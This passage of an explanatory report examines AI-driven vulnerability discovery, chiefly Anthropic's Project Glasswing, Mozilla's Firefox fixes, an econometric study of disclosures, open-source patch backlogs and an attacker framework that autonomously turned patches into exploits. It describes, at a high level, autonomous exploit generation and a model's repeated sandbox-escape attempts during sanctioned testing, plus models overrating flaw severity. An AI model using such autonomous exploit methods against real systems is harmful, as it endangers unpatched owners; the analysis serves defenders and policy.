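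Whether the plan makes sense depends on what attackers would have without it. If they will soon have equally good agents anyway, defenders who build their own give attackers little new and gain time to prepare. If attackers are years behind, a leak could do more harm than the research prevents. The case for building looks stronger now than when the paper appeared in February 2026, because general-purpose models have since taken over AISI's test networks and open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. For the same reasons, specialised attacking agents add less to what defenders can already get, and the harder problem is deciding who may use the strongest models without safeguards.

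### What planted flaws and small networks leave out

Organisers who plant flaws also decide how hard they are to find. In the AI Cyber Challenge, they made many of the flaws in some C programs easy to find by fuzzing, because they wanted to use those programs to test patching. They also supplied the small test programs that feed inputs to the code, and excluded five projects that lacked them from the scoring. Defenders of neglected software may have to write such test programs first. A patch could also earn points in the contest without any maintainer accepting it.

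The 23 matches left out most of what slows defenders down. The defending agent knew that an attack was coming, had one machine to protect and needed no one's permission to change it. But attackers also lacked some of their usual advantages, such as weeks to prepare and employees to trick into giving up a password. It is hard to say which side benefited more from these simpler conditions. Both contests also took place in 2025 with models that are now old, so Claude Sonnet 4's success rates are weak evidence of how a match between two agents from late 2026 would go.

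Calculating a percentage such as 86% also requires knowing how many flaws there are, which is possible only when someone has planted them. The organisations that search real software in Anthropic's Project Glasswing can count only the flaws they find.

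## Project Glasswing: a strong model for selected defenders first

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public. Instead, selected defenders would get it first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The model later completed AISI's first simulated network attack. By November, enough public data existed to estimate what the defenders had gained.

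### The partners and the money

Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. The model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many products use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous answers, so a public release would have helped attackers and defenders at the same time. Giving the model to defenders first fitted the exception Bostrom had allowed for in 2002.

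Project Glasswing had twelve launch partners, including Anthropic. The others were Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. Together they make much of the software that other organisations depend on, including operating systems, browsers and the software in network equipment. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organisations it did not name. All of them could use the model to look for flaws in their own programs and in open-source ones.

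To pay for this work, Anthropic promised credits worth as much as $100 million. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. At those prices, $100 million would cover 4 trillion tokens of reading or 800 billion of writing. Split equally among 50 organisations, it comes to $2 million each, about 15 times what each finalist in the AI Cyber Challenge could spend. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to OpenSSF and the related project Alpha-Omega, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The credits can pay for writing patches as well as finding flaws, but Anthropic offered 25 times as much in credits as it gave in money to open-source maintainers.

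In June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before getting the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools, while the programme had reached about 200. In October, Anthropic moved the programme's members into a wider scheme with three tiers of access.

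### How Mozilla repaired Firefox

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was not a launch partner, but it tested an early version of the model. Mozilla announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 flaws found with Claude Opus 4.6.

Mozilla's engineers described the work at greater length in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. They had built a harness, a program that gives a model its tools and instructions, on top of their existing fuzzing systems. The harness started many temporary virtual machines and had the model look for flaws in a particular file on each one. The model had to write a test that triggered any flaw it reported, which eliminated most wrong guesses. Mozilla then removed duplicates, judged how serious each flaw was, wrote and reviewed a patch, and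 released it. More than 100 people contributed code.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary activity such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 needed unusual steps from the victim, and 11 were minor. Fuzzing had for years missed one flaw that let a page cause an error by adding more than 65,535 rows to a table, which overflowed the space Firefox had reserved for a number.

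Few of these flaws would have been enough on their own for a successful attack. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a closed-off process with few permissions, so an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to reach the rest of the computer. Mozilla assumes that any serious flaw might be usable in practice, and spends its time fixing flaws rather than writing exploits to test them.

Mozilla saw in its logs that the model had tried many times to escape the browser's sandbox by a method that outside researchers had used in earlier years. Every attempt failed because Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block the method altogether instead of patching each case. Such a change also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

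Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Besides the 271 flaws, these fixed 41 that outsiders had reported and 111 that Mozilla had found itself. About a third of those 111 were found with the same model during work on other releases. Mozilla warned that other teams might have to put everything else aside to do the same. A browser maker with a large security team can do that for a few months, but a hospital's software supplier may not have the staff.

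Mozilla was optimistic that attackers would lose some of their advantage. In the past, they could spend months of expert effort finding one flaw that automated tools had missed, but this helps them less if machines can find everything that people can. Mozilla judged that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw in the results. It also argued that a program like Firefox has a finite number of flaws, so defenders can eventually find them all. This is the late stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, which lasts only while defenders repair flaws faster than new code adds them. Mozilla planned to scan changes as programmers make them, and warned that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand.

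### How much was due to the model?

Mozilla attributes the increase from 22 flaws to 271 to both better models and better ways of using them. It built its harness between the two searches, and its monthly repairs had already risen to between 60 and 70 in February and March, before Firefox 150. The twelvefold increase therefore doesn't measure the improvement in the model alone.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to isolate the model's abilities from everything else. It combined about fifteen security tests into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models equal, partly because several published comparisons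 used an early version of Mythos Preview, much weaker than the one Glasswing members received.

Most of these tests measure how well a model exploits a flaw it has been told about. Defenders most need models to discover flaws, but Epoch AI found no good current test of how well models do this in source code. The other evidence on discovery was mixed. Glasswing members reported finding many flaws, but they had up to $100 million in credits, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. In the program curl, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. This is weak evidence against the model, because curl's maintainers had already searched the program thoroughly with several AI tools, which left little to find.

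Epoch AI thought the practical gain for defenders was fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. A model that can write an exploit can prove that a flaw is real, which saves human reviewers a lot of time. But the evidence of progress was strongest for writing exploits, which attackers need more than defenders do. This strengthens the case for withholding the model, but gives little indication of how much defenders gained from having it.

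The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models "just not true", and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. He was right that outsiders could not check most of the findings, but he gave no test results. AISI had found that Mythos was a step up over earlier models, at a time when abilities in the field were already rising fast.

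The number of published flaws rose steeply after the launch. Epoch AI (2026) found that 21 large organisations published about 1,550 serious CVEs in June and 2,500 in July, compared with an earlier monthly record of about 490. It cautioned that part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws. Measuring the effect of access to the model required comparing firms that had it with firms that did not.

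### Comparing firms with and without access

Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, made that comparison in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). Mosk assembled a record of 177,104 flaws published between January 2024 and October 2026. All are CVEs except 720 from China's national database. The firms with access are the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and several makers of home routers. None of them could join, because Anthropic has barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025.

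Suppose, for example, that a firm with access published 30 flaws a month before the launch and 75 a month afterwards, while a firm without access went from 5 to 6. We can't attribute the first firm's whole rise to the model, because public AI tools improved over the same months and interest in finding flaws grew. The first firm's count grew 2.5-fold and the second's 1.2-fold. Dividing 2.5 by 1.2 gives about 2.1, so access roughly doubled the first firm's disclosures, provided that both counts would otherwise have grown in the same proportion. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

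Mosk applied it to every firm at once, over the six months before the launch and the six months after, with the equation

log(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access + error.

N is the number of flaws a firm published in a month. The firm term accounts for some firms always publishing more than others, and the month term for anything that affected all firms in a given month. Access is 1 for a firm that has the model and 0 otherwise. Mosk added 1 to N because many small firms published nothing in some months, and zero has no logarithm. β measures the effect of access. It was 0.784, and e^0.784 is about 2.2, so firms with access published about 2.2 times as many flaws as the comparison predicts they would have without it. For the average Glasswing firm, this means about 36 flaws a month on top of the usual 29.

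The raw increase was larger than the main estimate. The average Glasswing firm went from disclosing 29 flaws a month to about 116, while the Chinese total rose by less than a quarter. The main estimate is lower because it weights every firm equally, and the increase was greatest at very large firms such as Microsoft and Google. Using a method that works on the counts themselves, and so gives more weight to large firms, Mosk estimated that disclosures roughly tripled.

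Many of the extra flaws were serious. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150 per cent. Disclosures of flaws that an attacker can use over the internet without a password or any help from the victim roughly doubled. The firms also found more than memory errors, which AI detects most easily because they make a program crash. Disclosures of other types rose at least as much.

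### Repair times and outside researchers

If the firms had found more flaws than their engineers could handle, repairs should have slowed. Mosk examined flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had bought from researchers and reported to software makers. Glasswing firms took no longer than before to repair these, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. Linux distributions, which package other people's software for users, still had a median delay of one day.

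These measures leave out flaws that nobody has repaired or published yet, possibly a great many. In May, Anthropic's first progress report on *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that the project's roughly 50 partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in a month. Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is so wide that the firms may have kept up with the flaws they published while falling behind on the rest.

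The model also affected people who did not have it. Many software makers pay outside researchers a bounty for each valid flaw they report. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who were credited with reporting at least one flaw in 2024 and did not work for a Glasswing firm. Compared with researchers who had never worked on Glasswing firms' code, those who had worked only on that code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were no more likely to stop working. The model therefore shifted some experts' attention to other software.

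The effect on each person was small. Researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code each found about one fewer flaw there every two years. Part of the decline may have begun earlier, since the number of flaws they found in Glasswing code was already falling gradually in 2025.

Outsiders' reports to the Glasswing firms tripled, mostly from people who had no credits in 2024. The firms' own teams increased their finds eightfold, from about 4 a month per firm to 32, but this accounts for only about a third of the total increase. Outsiders account for about two fifths, and nobody knows who found the rest. Some of those outsiders may have worked for organisations with the model, but most individual researchers did not have it. The eightfold rise is therefore better evidence of the effect of access than the headline figure, which partly reflects other people searching harder.

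### Does the estimate hold up?

Anthropic picked very large American firms as partners, and these might have pulled ahead of Chinese router makers in 2026 anyway. Mosk found no clear difference in trend between the groups in the months before access. He also tested a false launch date a year earlier and found no effect, as he should have if the method works. For the actual launch, however, the size of the estimated effect depends a good deal on the comparison used. The table gives his estimates as percentages.

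| Comparison | Change in disclosures by firms with access |
|---|---|
| All 267 Chinese firms | +120% |
| The same, leaving out Google | +100% |
| The same, allowing Glasswing firms their own steady growth since 2024 | +99% |
| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | about +90% |
| All Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
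| All Chinese firms, with a pretended launch in April 2025 | −3% |

The row for Opus 4.6 matters because Chinese firms were barred from all of Anthropic's models, so some of the Glasswing firms' advantage could have come from this public model, released in February 2026. Allowing for this roughly halves the effect of Mythos Preview. That reduction may be too large, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March, and this calculation counts that month's gains towards Opus.

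The comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Intel and Adobe, is fairer in some ways, since these firms resemble the partners more closely and could buy the same public models. It gives the smallest effect, which is only weakly significant by the more usual of Mosk's two statistical tests. It covers just two months after the launch, because some of these firms may have joined in June. It also probably understates the effect, because the 26 include Cloudflare, which had found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's May report. Counting a firm that has the model among those without it makes the gap between the groups look smaller. So although access very probably raised disclosures, "more than doubled" is near the upper end of what careful comparisons support.

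The firms might also have discovered the flaws much earlier and chosen to publish them in the spring. A firm reserves a CVE number when it accepts a report or confirms a flaw, so Mosk measured the time from reservation to publication. The median fell from 75 days to 22, and flaws that had waited more than three months did not become more common. That makes a release of old flaws unlikely, although a firm that reserves its numbers only once a patch is ready would have short waits even for flaws it had known about for a long time.

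A single CVE can also cover many flaws. Mozilla grouped 316 flaws in Firefox 150, including the 271, under three CVE numbers. Mozilla is not one of Mosk's 13 firms, but if any of those firms group the flaws they find in this way, the counts leave out most of the increase.

Chinese disclosure rules also complicate the comparison. Since 2021 Chinese firms have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and nobody may share the details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the authorities had begun to hold back more flaws after April, the Glasswing firms would have looked better by comparison. Mosk found that Chinese firms themselves instead published more flaws after the launch, about 62 a month, up from 46. The share that independent bodies published hardly changed, and the number of independent researchers credited for flaws in Chinese products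 rose from 50 to 57 a month. Mosk accepts that no public data could reveal flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

The study also cannot separate the model's effect from the other benefits of membership. Members received credits, shared methods and had Anthropic's attention, and their managers had a public reason to put security first. Mosk's estimate of the combined effect is enough for a government deciding whether to support a similar programme, but it does not answer Epoch AI's question of whether an older model with the same money would have done nearly as well.

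### Leaving out Chinese firms

Mosk compares the ban on Chinese and Russian firms to an export control, except that a private company imposed it. The ban also harms defence outside those countries. The flaws in Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals hijack in large numbers and link into networks. These networks can attack targets anywhere, so the flaws also put organisations such as American hospitals at risk.

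On the other hand, a Chinese firm that used the model would have to send each new flaw it found to its government within two days, quite possibly before it had a patch. Sharing the model would also give more people the chance to write exploits with it. Anthropic could avoid that risk of misuse by searching Chinese products itself and reporting the flaws to their makers, but the makers would still have to send the flaws to their government.

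### Did attackers do worse?

More disclosures are useful only if they lead to fewer successful attacks. Mosk used two lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and a larger one from the security company VulnCheck. Of the Glasswing firms' flaws published before the launch, attackers had exploited 1.4 per cent by a month after publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days, flaws already being exploited when they became public.

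The share of published flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number did not change. The Glasswing firms together had about 6.5 exploited flaws a month both before and after the launch, counting exploitation up to three months after publication. The share can fall even if defenders prevent no attacks. Suppose firms publish 400 flaws and attackers exploit six, or 1.5 per cent. If AI then finds another 400 that no attacker knew about, the firms publish 800, attackers still exploit six, and the share falls to 0.75 per cent.

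Mosk makes this point himself and explains why the share of zero-days in particular would fall. Firms often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code usually has no attack connected with it. Adding many model-found flaws to the total lowers the percentage of zero-days almost automatically.

The fall in the share of flaws exploited is also less certain than the rise in disclosures. Attacks on Chinese products come to light a median of 175 days after publication, so few show up within a month. In the main window, attackers exploited only eight flaws in Chinese products within three months of publication. Attacks on the 26 large non-Chinese firms come to light about as fast as attacks on Glasswing firms. Relative to those 26 firms, the share of Glasswing firms' flaws exploited within three months fell by about two thirds, but the fall in the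 share exploited within one month was not statistically significant. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

The figures do show that a large increase in published flaws did not bring a matching increase in attacks, even though every disclosure tells attackers where to look. The number of Glasswing flaws with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, yet attackers did not noticeably use more of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which disputes the programme's value for open-source software, reports only two known exploited flaws among 442 CVEs it attributes to Anthropic. Mosk's counts are small, though, so they are consistent with a moderate rise or fall in attacks on these firms, but not with a doubling.

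If the programme prevents attacks, the benefit should appear later. Before the launch, attackers had already largely developed the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to distinguish from chance in half a year. The main purpose of a head start is to repair flaws before attackers have comparable models and can find those flaws themselves. Six months of data from a period when few attackers had such models can't show whether this works.

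Attackers are exploiting more flaws across the software industry. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that the group counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a rise from about 11 a month to about 18. The increase came mainly from flaws that were already public, not from new zero-days. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what a patch fixed.

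This does not contradict Mosk, whose count of exploited flaws covers 39 large firms and flaws published up to May. But it points to a gap in his data, which show when a software maker publishes a patch but not when, or whether, its customers install it. If attackers can turn a patch into an exploit within days, a customer who takes three months to install the patch may be in more danger after the disclosure than before, when perhaps only the model had found the flaw.

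## Repairing the flaws that AI finds

Large software makers can assign engineers to fix the flaws their AI finds, and Mosk saw no slowdown in the repairs that Glasswing firms published. Many open-source projects depend on a handful of maintainers, some of them volunteers, who decide what goes into the program. Anthropic searches these projects for flaws and publishes counts of what happens to the ones it finds, so outsiders can track them from discovery to repair.

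### From candidate to patch

Any crash or suspected flaw that Claude finds starts as a candidate. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and, if it is real, writes a report for the maintainers. The maintainers then write and release a patch, which everyone who runs the program has to install. The counts below come from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard for this work, as of 2 November.

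| Stage | Findings | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 37,966 | Claude |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Outside security firms |
| Confirmed | 6,009 | Outside security firms |
| Reported, in 680 projects | 5,087 | Anthropic and the firms |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |
| Installed | Unknown | Everyone who runs the software |

Some findings skip stages. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

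AI has made the first stage much faster. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test on which models found under 20 per cent of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. People still do most of the rest. The firms had reviewed about one candidate in six, and only 1,862 of the findings they confirmed had reached maintainers by this route. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says it is holding back many real flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them. Anthropic had already written in May that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch flaws, rather than how fast anyone could find them.

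The firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the findings they reviewed, but this figure includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The firms also receive the most serious-looking findings first, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates they have not reviewed.

### Why one count is 629 and another is 217

The 629 patched flaws are about 12 per cent of those reported. A week later VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws out of all 37,966 candidates, or 0.6 per cent, and called the result a "staggering failure".

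VulnCheck took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger, a public list with an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. An entry begins as little more than a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the details of the finding, which outsiders can later use to check that Anthropic did not change those details. Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure window closes, as its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. The window gives maintainers time to repair a flaw before its details become public. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who has followed the programme since April, cites a 90-day limit and a 45-day wait after a patch.

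The dashboard total includes a flaw as soon as the maintainers release a patch, even if they never answered the report. A flaw repaired in October could therefore be among the 629 but not appear as fixed in the ledger.

This delay probably explains only part of the gap. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found the same mismatch in early September, when the dashboard total was 421 and the ledger listed 202. All 421 of those patches were more than 45 days old by 2 November, yet the ledger still listed only 217. Either Anthropic extended the window for many of them, which its policy allows, or, as Garrity suspects, it carelessly let the labels go out of date.

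The larger number seems to be the better estimate of how many patches exist. VulnCheck's own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic has 442 entries, and software makers usually publish a CVE when they have a patch. However, the larger number is harder to check because most of the details are still secret.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck reported that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes, while the dashboard shows 208 more patches over the same period. Anthropic labels a finding a duplicate when it turns out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. The rise in duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600 therefore does not show, as VulnCheck suggested, that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic left them unreported. Better evidence for Garrity's worry, though on a much smaller scale, is that by September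 maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

Comparing fixes with candidates is unfair in any case, since nobody has checked most of the candidates. But patching is slow even on Anthropic's figures. The number of patches rose by 208 in eight weeks, or roughly four a day, while 4,458 reported findings had no patch. At that pace maintainers would need more than three years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing new. Some of those reports are wrong or trivial, so the real backlog is smaller. How much smaller depends on what the reports contain, and one maintainer has published a full account.

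### Forty-five reports to curl

On 5 November Anthropic sent the maintainers of curl, the file-transfer program that had also featured in the AI Cyber Challenge, an automated email they had asked for, with 45 reports of security flaws and 23 of ordinary bugs. A few days later VulnCheck wrote that the maintainers had rejected 19 of the 34 reports published by then as not being security flaws, accepted six as minor and left nine undecided.

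Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported the final tally for the 45 reports. The maintainers accepted five as security flaws, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have introduced the flaw it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports, or 91 per cent, pointed to something that needed fixing, but only 11 per cent described a security flaw.

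Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, found the reports to be of high quality but said that far too many bugs were labelled as vulnerabilities. Some of the rejections came about because the project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a minor flaw. He also found the reports much too long and said they tended to describe problems no user had ever run into. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unrepaired. He said the project might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

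Curl has been searched for flaws unusually thoroughly, so other projects may get more serious reports. But maintainers elsewhere also rate the findings lower than Claude does. In Garrity's September comparison of findings that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Anthropic attributes the gap to projects' own rules for severity, which Claude cannot see when it writes the report. The outside firms agreed with Claude's rating 88 per cent of the time, which suggests that a check by security experts does not replace the judgement of someone who knows how people use the program.

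The 45 reports had skipped even that check. They came from OSS Scanner, a free service that Anthropic launched on 8 October because, in its words, it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Projects that enrol get reports directly from the model as soon as a scan ends. This removes the queue at the security firms but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it is of least use to the projects that are furthest behind.

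*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. In November Anthropic lowered its totals after discovering that many of its reported findings were duplicates of one another, so some maintainers may well have read about the same flaw twice.

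### A published patch starts a race

An attacker looking for a new flaw has to search a whole program without knowing whether it contains one. Once a patch is released, the attacker knows that there is a flaw to find. In an open-source program the change is public, so anyone can see which lines the maintainers altered and work backwards to the mistake. Everyone who has not yet installed the patch is then in more danger than before its release. Anthropic waits 45 days before publishing its own description of the flaw, but attackers can still see the changed code in the meantime.

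Working out a flaw from its patch used to take an expert. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers who had used AI to do it. Google's analysts had found an exposed server containing a framework that connected several language models. According to Riley's (2026) *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, the framework compared popular web applications before and after each patch, drafted an exploit for the flaw it inferred and ran it, all without human involvement. Two months earlier, Google had said it knew of no fully autonomous attack system in use against real targets.

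The server also held data stolen from victims, apparently mostly from French media, entertainment and education websites. It is unclear how much of this data came from the automated exploits, because the server also held ordinary break-in tools and a note in the settings described the automated part as a pilot. The finding is good evidence that somebody has built and used such a system, but weak evidence of how well it works. Markovic (2026) adds in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that defenders now face large numbers of AI-written exploits that do not work. For now, these frameworks also leave obvious traces, so they are easier to detect than a careful human intruder.

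In late August, attackers were exploiting two flaws in a print-management product as zero-days. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, security researchers had used language models to write working exploits. Four days after the disclosure, attackers began a campaign that probably relied on AI-written exploits and went on to hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the intruders gained control of the whole network within minutes.

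Google's analysts think attackers may start to prefer patched flaws to new ones, because a patch gives the model a small amount of material to study. If so, each of the 629 patches could also direct a system like the one on that server to a flaw.

### Who is left exposed

How dangerous the race is depends on how fast owners install patches. Suppose that half of the owners who still lack a patch install it in every period of h days. If attackers have a working exploit t days after the patch comes out, the share of owners still exposed at that moment is

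0.5^(t/h).

The table gives this share for three speeds of installation.

| Half the owners install within | Exploit after 30 days | Exploit after 4 days | Exploit after 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | almost none | 6% | 50% |
| 1 week | 5% | 67% | 91% |
| 3 months | 79% | 97% | 99% |

The last row may be closest to reality. Exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, according to research by the credit-rating company Moody's that Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. Patching times vary widely between owners, and this average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have used, which owners ought to treat as urgent.

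Faster exploits make the largest difference to organisations in the middle row, which patch within a week or so. They used to be ahead of most attackers, but with one-day exploits they usually no longer are. Organisations in the bottom row were already exposed, but they now face more attackers because automation makes even small targets worth trying.

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls the slowest group, which spends very little on security, "trailing-edge organizations". The paper argues that theories about the offence-defence balance do not describe their situation. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result that more searching on both sides eventually helps the defender assumes that the defender reacts. The example of the program with 100 flaws also assumes this, because the defender repairs each flaw instantly. A company reacts only if it bears the cost of a break-in itself and can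 change its defences in time. According to the paper, a large share of companies fail at least one of these conditions. The small organisations that cannot afford enough security often include providers of critical infrastructure.

The argument seems right to me, both for firms too small to make repairs and for large ones that neglect them, but the two need different help. A water company that cannot afford a technician needs money or a supplier who does the work. A retailer that could afford one but loses little when thieves take its customers' data needs a reason to care, such as legal liability. Finding more flaws in the original program helps neither of them. It may even do harm for a while, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its published patch and use it against organisations that haven't installed the patch.

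Owners of affected products also face a delay they cannot control. Few people install an open-source component directly. It usually comes inside a router, a medical device or another company's program. The product's maker must then adopt the repaired version and send out its own update. A flaw can be among Anthropic's 629 while every product that contains the component is still vulnerable, and Anthropic warns that a released patch may not be widely installed.

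### Would AI-written patches help?

AI can write both the report of a flaw and the patch for it, and several of the reports to curl included a patch. Stenberg found some of these patches almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the repair.

Whether such drafts save time depends on how often they are wrong and how long they take to check. Let w be the time a maintainer needs to write a patch, r the time needed to check a draft, and e the share of drafts that turn out to be wrong and force the maintainer to start again. The average time per flaw with drafts is r + e × w, so they save time only when

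r < (1 − e) × w.

Reviewers rejected roughly 40 per cent of the patches that two simple agents wrote for the AI Cyber Challenge's tasks. At that error rate, AI patches save time only if checking one takes less than 60 per cent of the time that writing one would, which may not be true of a one-line repair to familiar code. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than those agents did, but nobody has published an error rate for the patches that Anthropic sends out. Shorter reports would reduce checking time straight away, and that looks easier than lowering the error rate.

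Skipping review would be reckless at anything like the contest's error rate. At that rate, 41 unreviewed patches for curl's real bugs would have put about 16 faulty changes into a program that much other software relies on. Anthropic does not suggest skipping review. SecurityWeek reported in August that the company's Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and proposes repairs, still requires a person to approve each repair.

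### Paying maintainers and installing patches automatically

If human attention limits repairs, the obvious remedy is to pay for more of maintainers' time. Anthropic's $4 million in donations would employ about 27 people for a year at $150,000 each, or one for every 25 projects on its dashboard. In August the company added $35 million for organisations that help maintainers, but in Claude credits rather than cash. Maintainers can use credits to sort reports and draft patches, but not to cover their living expenses. Using the credits to find more bugs would do little for a project that already has 40 unread reports.

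Funding takes time to help, because a new maintainer has to learn the code and earn the trust of the existing maintainers. This is a reason to favour groups that already know the projects. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, recommends building on the Linux Foundation and similar bodies, and supporting the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund and GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund.

Unlike the measures above, automatic updates get patches installed. They are the only remedy here that could move an organisation from the bottom row of the table to the top one without hiring anybody. If an exploit appears after four days, that move would cut the share of exposed owners from 97 per cent to 6 per cent. But a faulty update spreads just as fast. In July 2024 one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in a single day, including some in hospitals. A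 sensible compromise is to update a small share of machines first and wait a few hours for trouble, which adds little risk even if an exploit appears after one day. The case for automatic updates seems very strong for browsers and office computers. It is weaker for a machine that keeps a patient alive or a turbine running, where a failed update may do more damage than most intruders would. Until the patch is installed, owners of such machines need other protection, such as keeping them off the internet.

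### The federal clearinghouse

In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that uses AI to collect vulnerability reports from government and industry, pick out the critical ones and coordinate repairs. Participants include the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and Anthropic was expected to join (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). A month later CISA and the Treasury released a tool that identifies duplicate reports and helps to validate findings (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

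Removing duplicate reports before they reach maintainers would clearly be useful, since Anthropic found many among its own. Good advice on which patches to install first would also help. Attackers are known to have used very few of the flaws credited to Anthropic, so a hospital that could identify those few in advance would have very little urgent patching to do. But past attacks become a poorer guide to future ones once AI can write exploits for flaws that human attackers never thought worth the effort.

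Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much for its Gold Eagle programme, but agreed that it could help organisations set priorities. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order them, so it cannot force a company to act on its warnings. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run the programme from day to day or how it would protect the data. Its failure to explain the data protection is the more serious omission, because a central list of critical, unrepaired flaws would be a prime target for attackers.

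## Vetting who may use the strongest security models

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Project Glasswing, but a company cannot choose 50,000 organisations the way it can choose 50. It needs rules for who qualifies and what each of them may do if it is to give strong models to defenders on that scale. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had proposed a way to set such rules a year earlier in *Asymmetry by Design* (2025).

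### Promote, manage or deny

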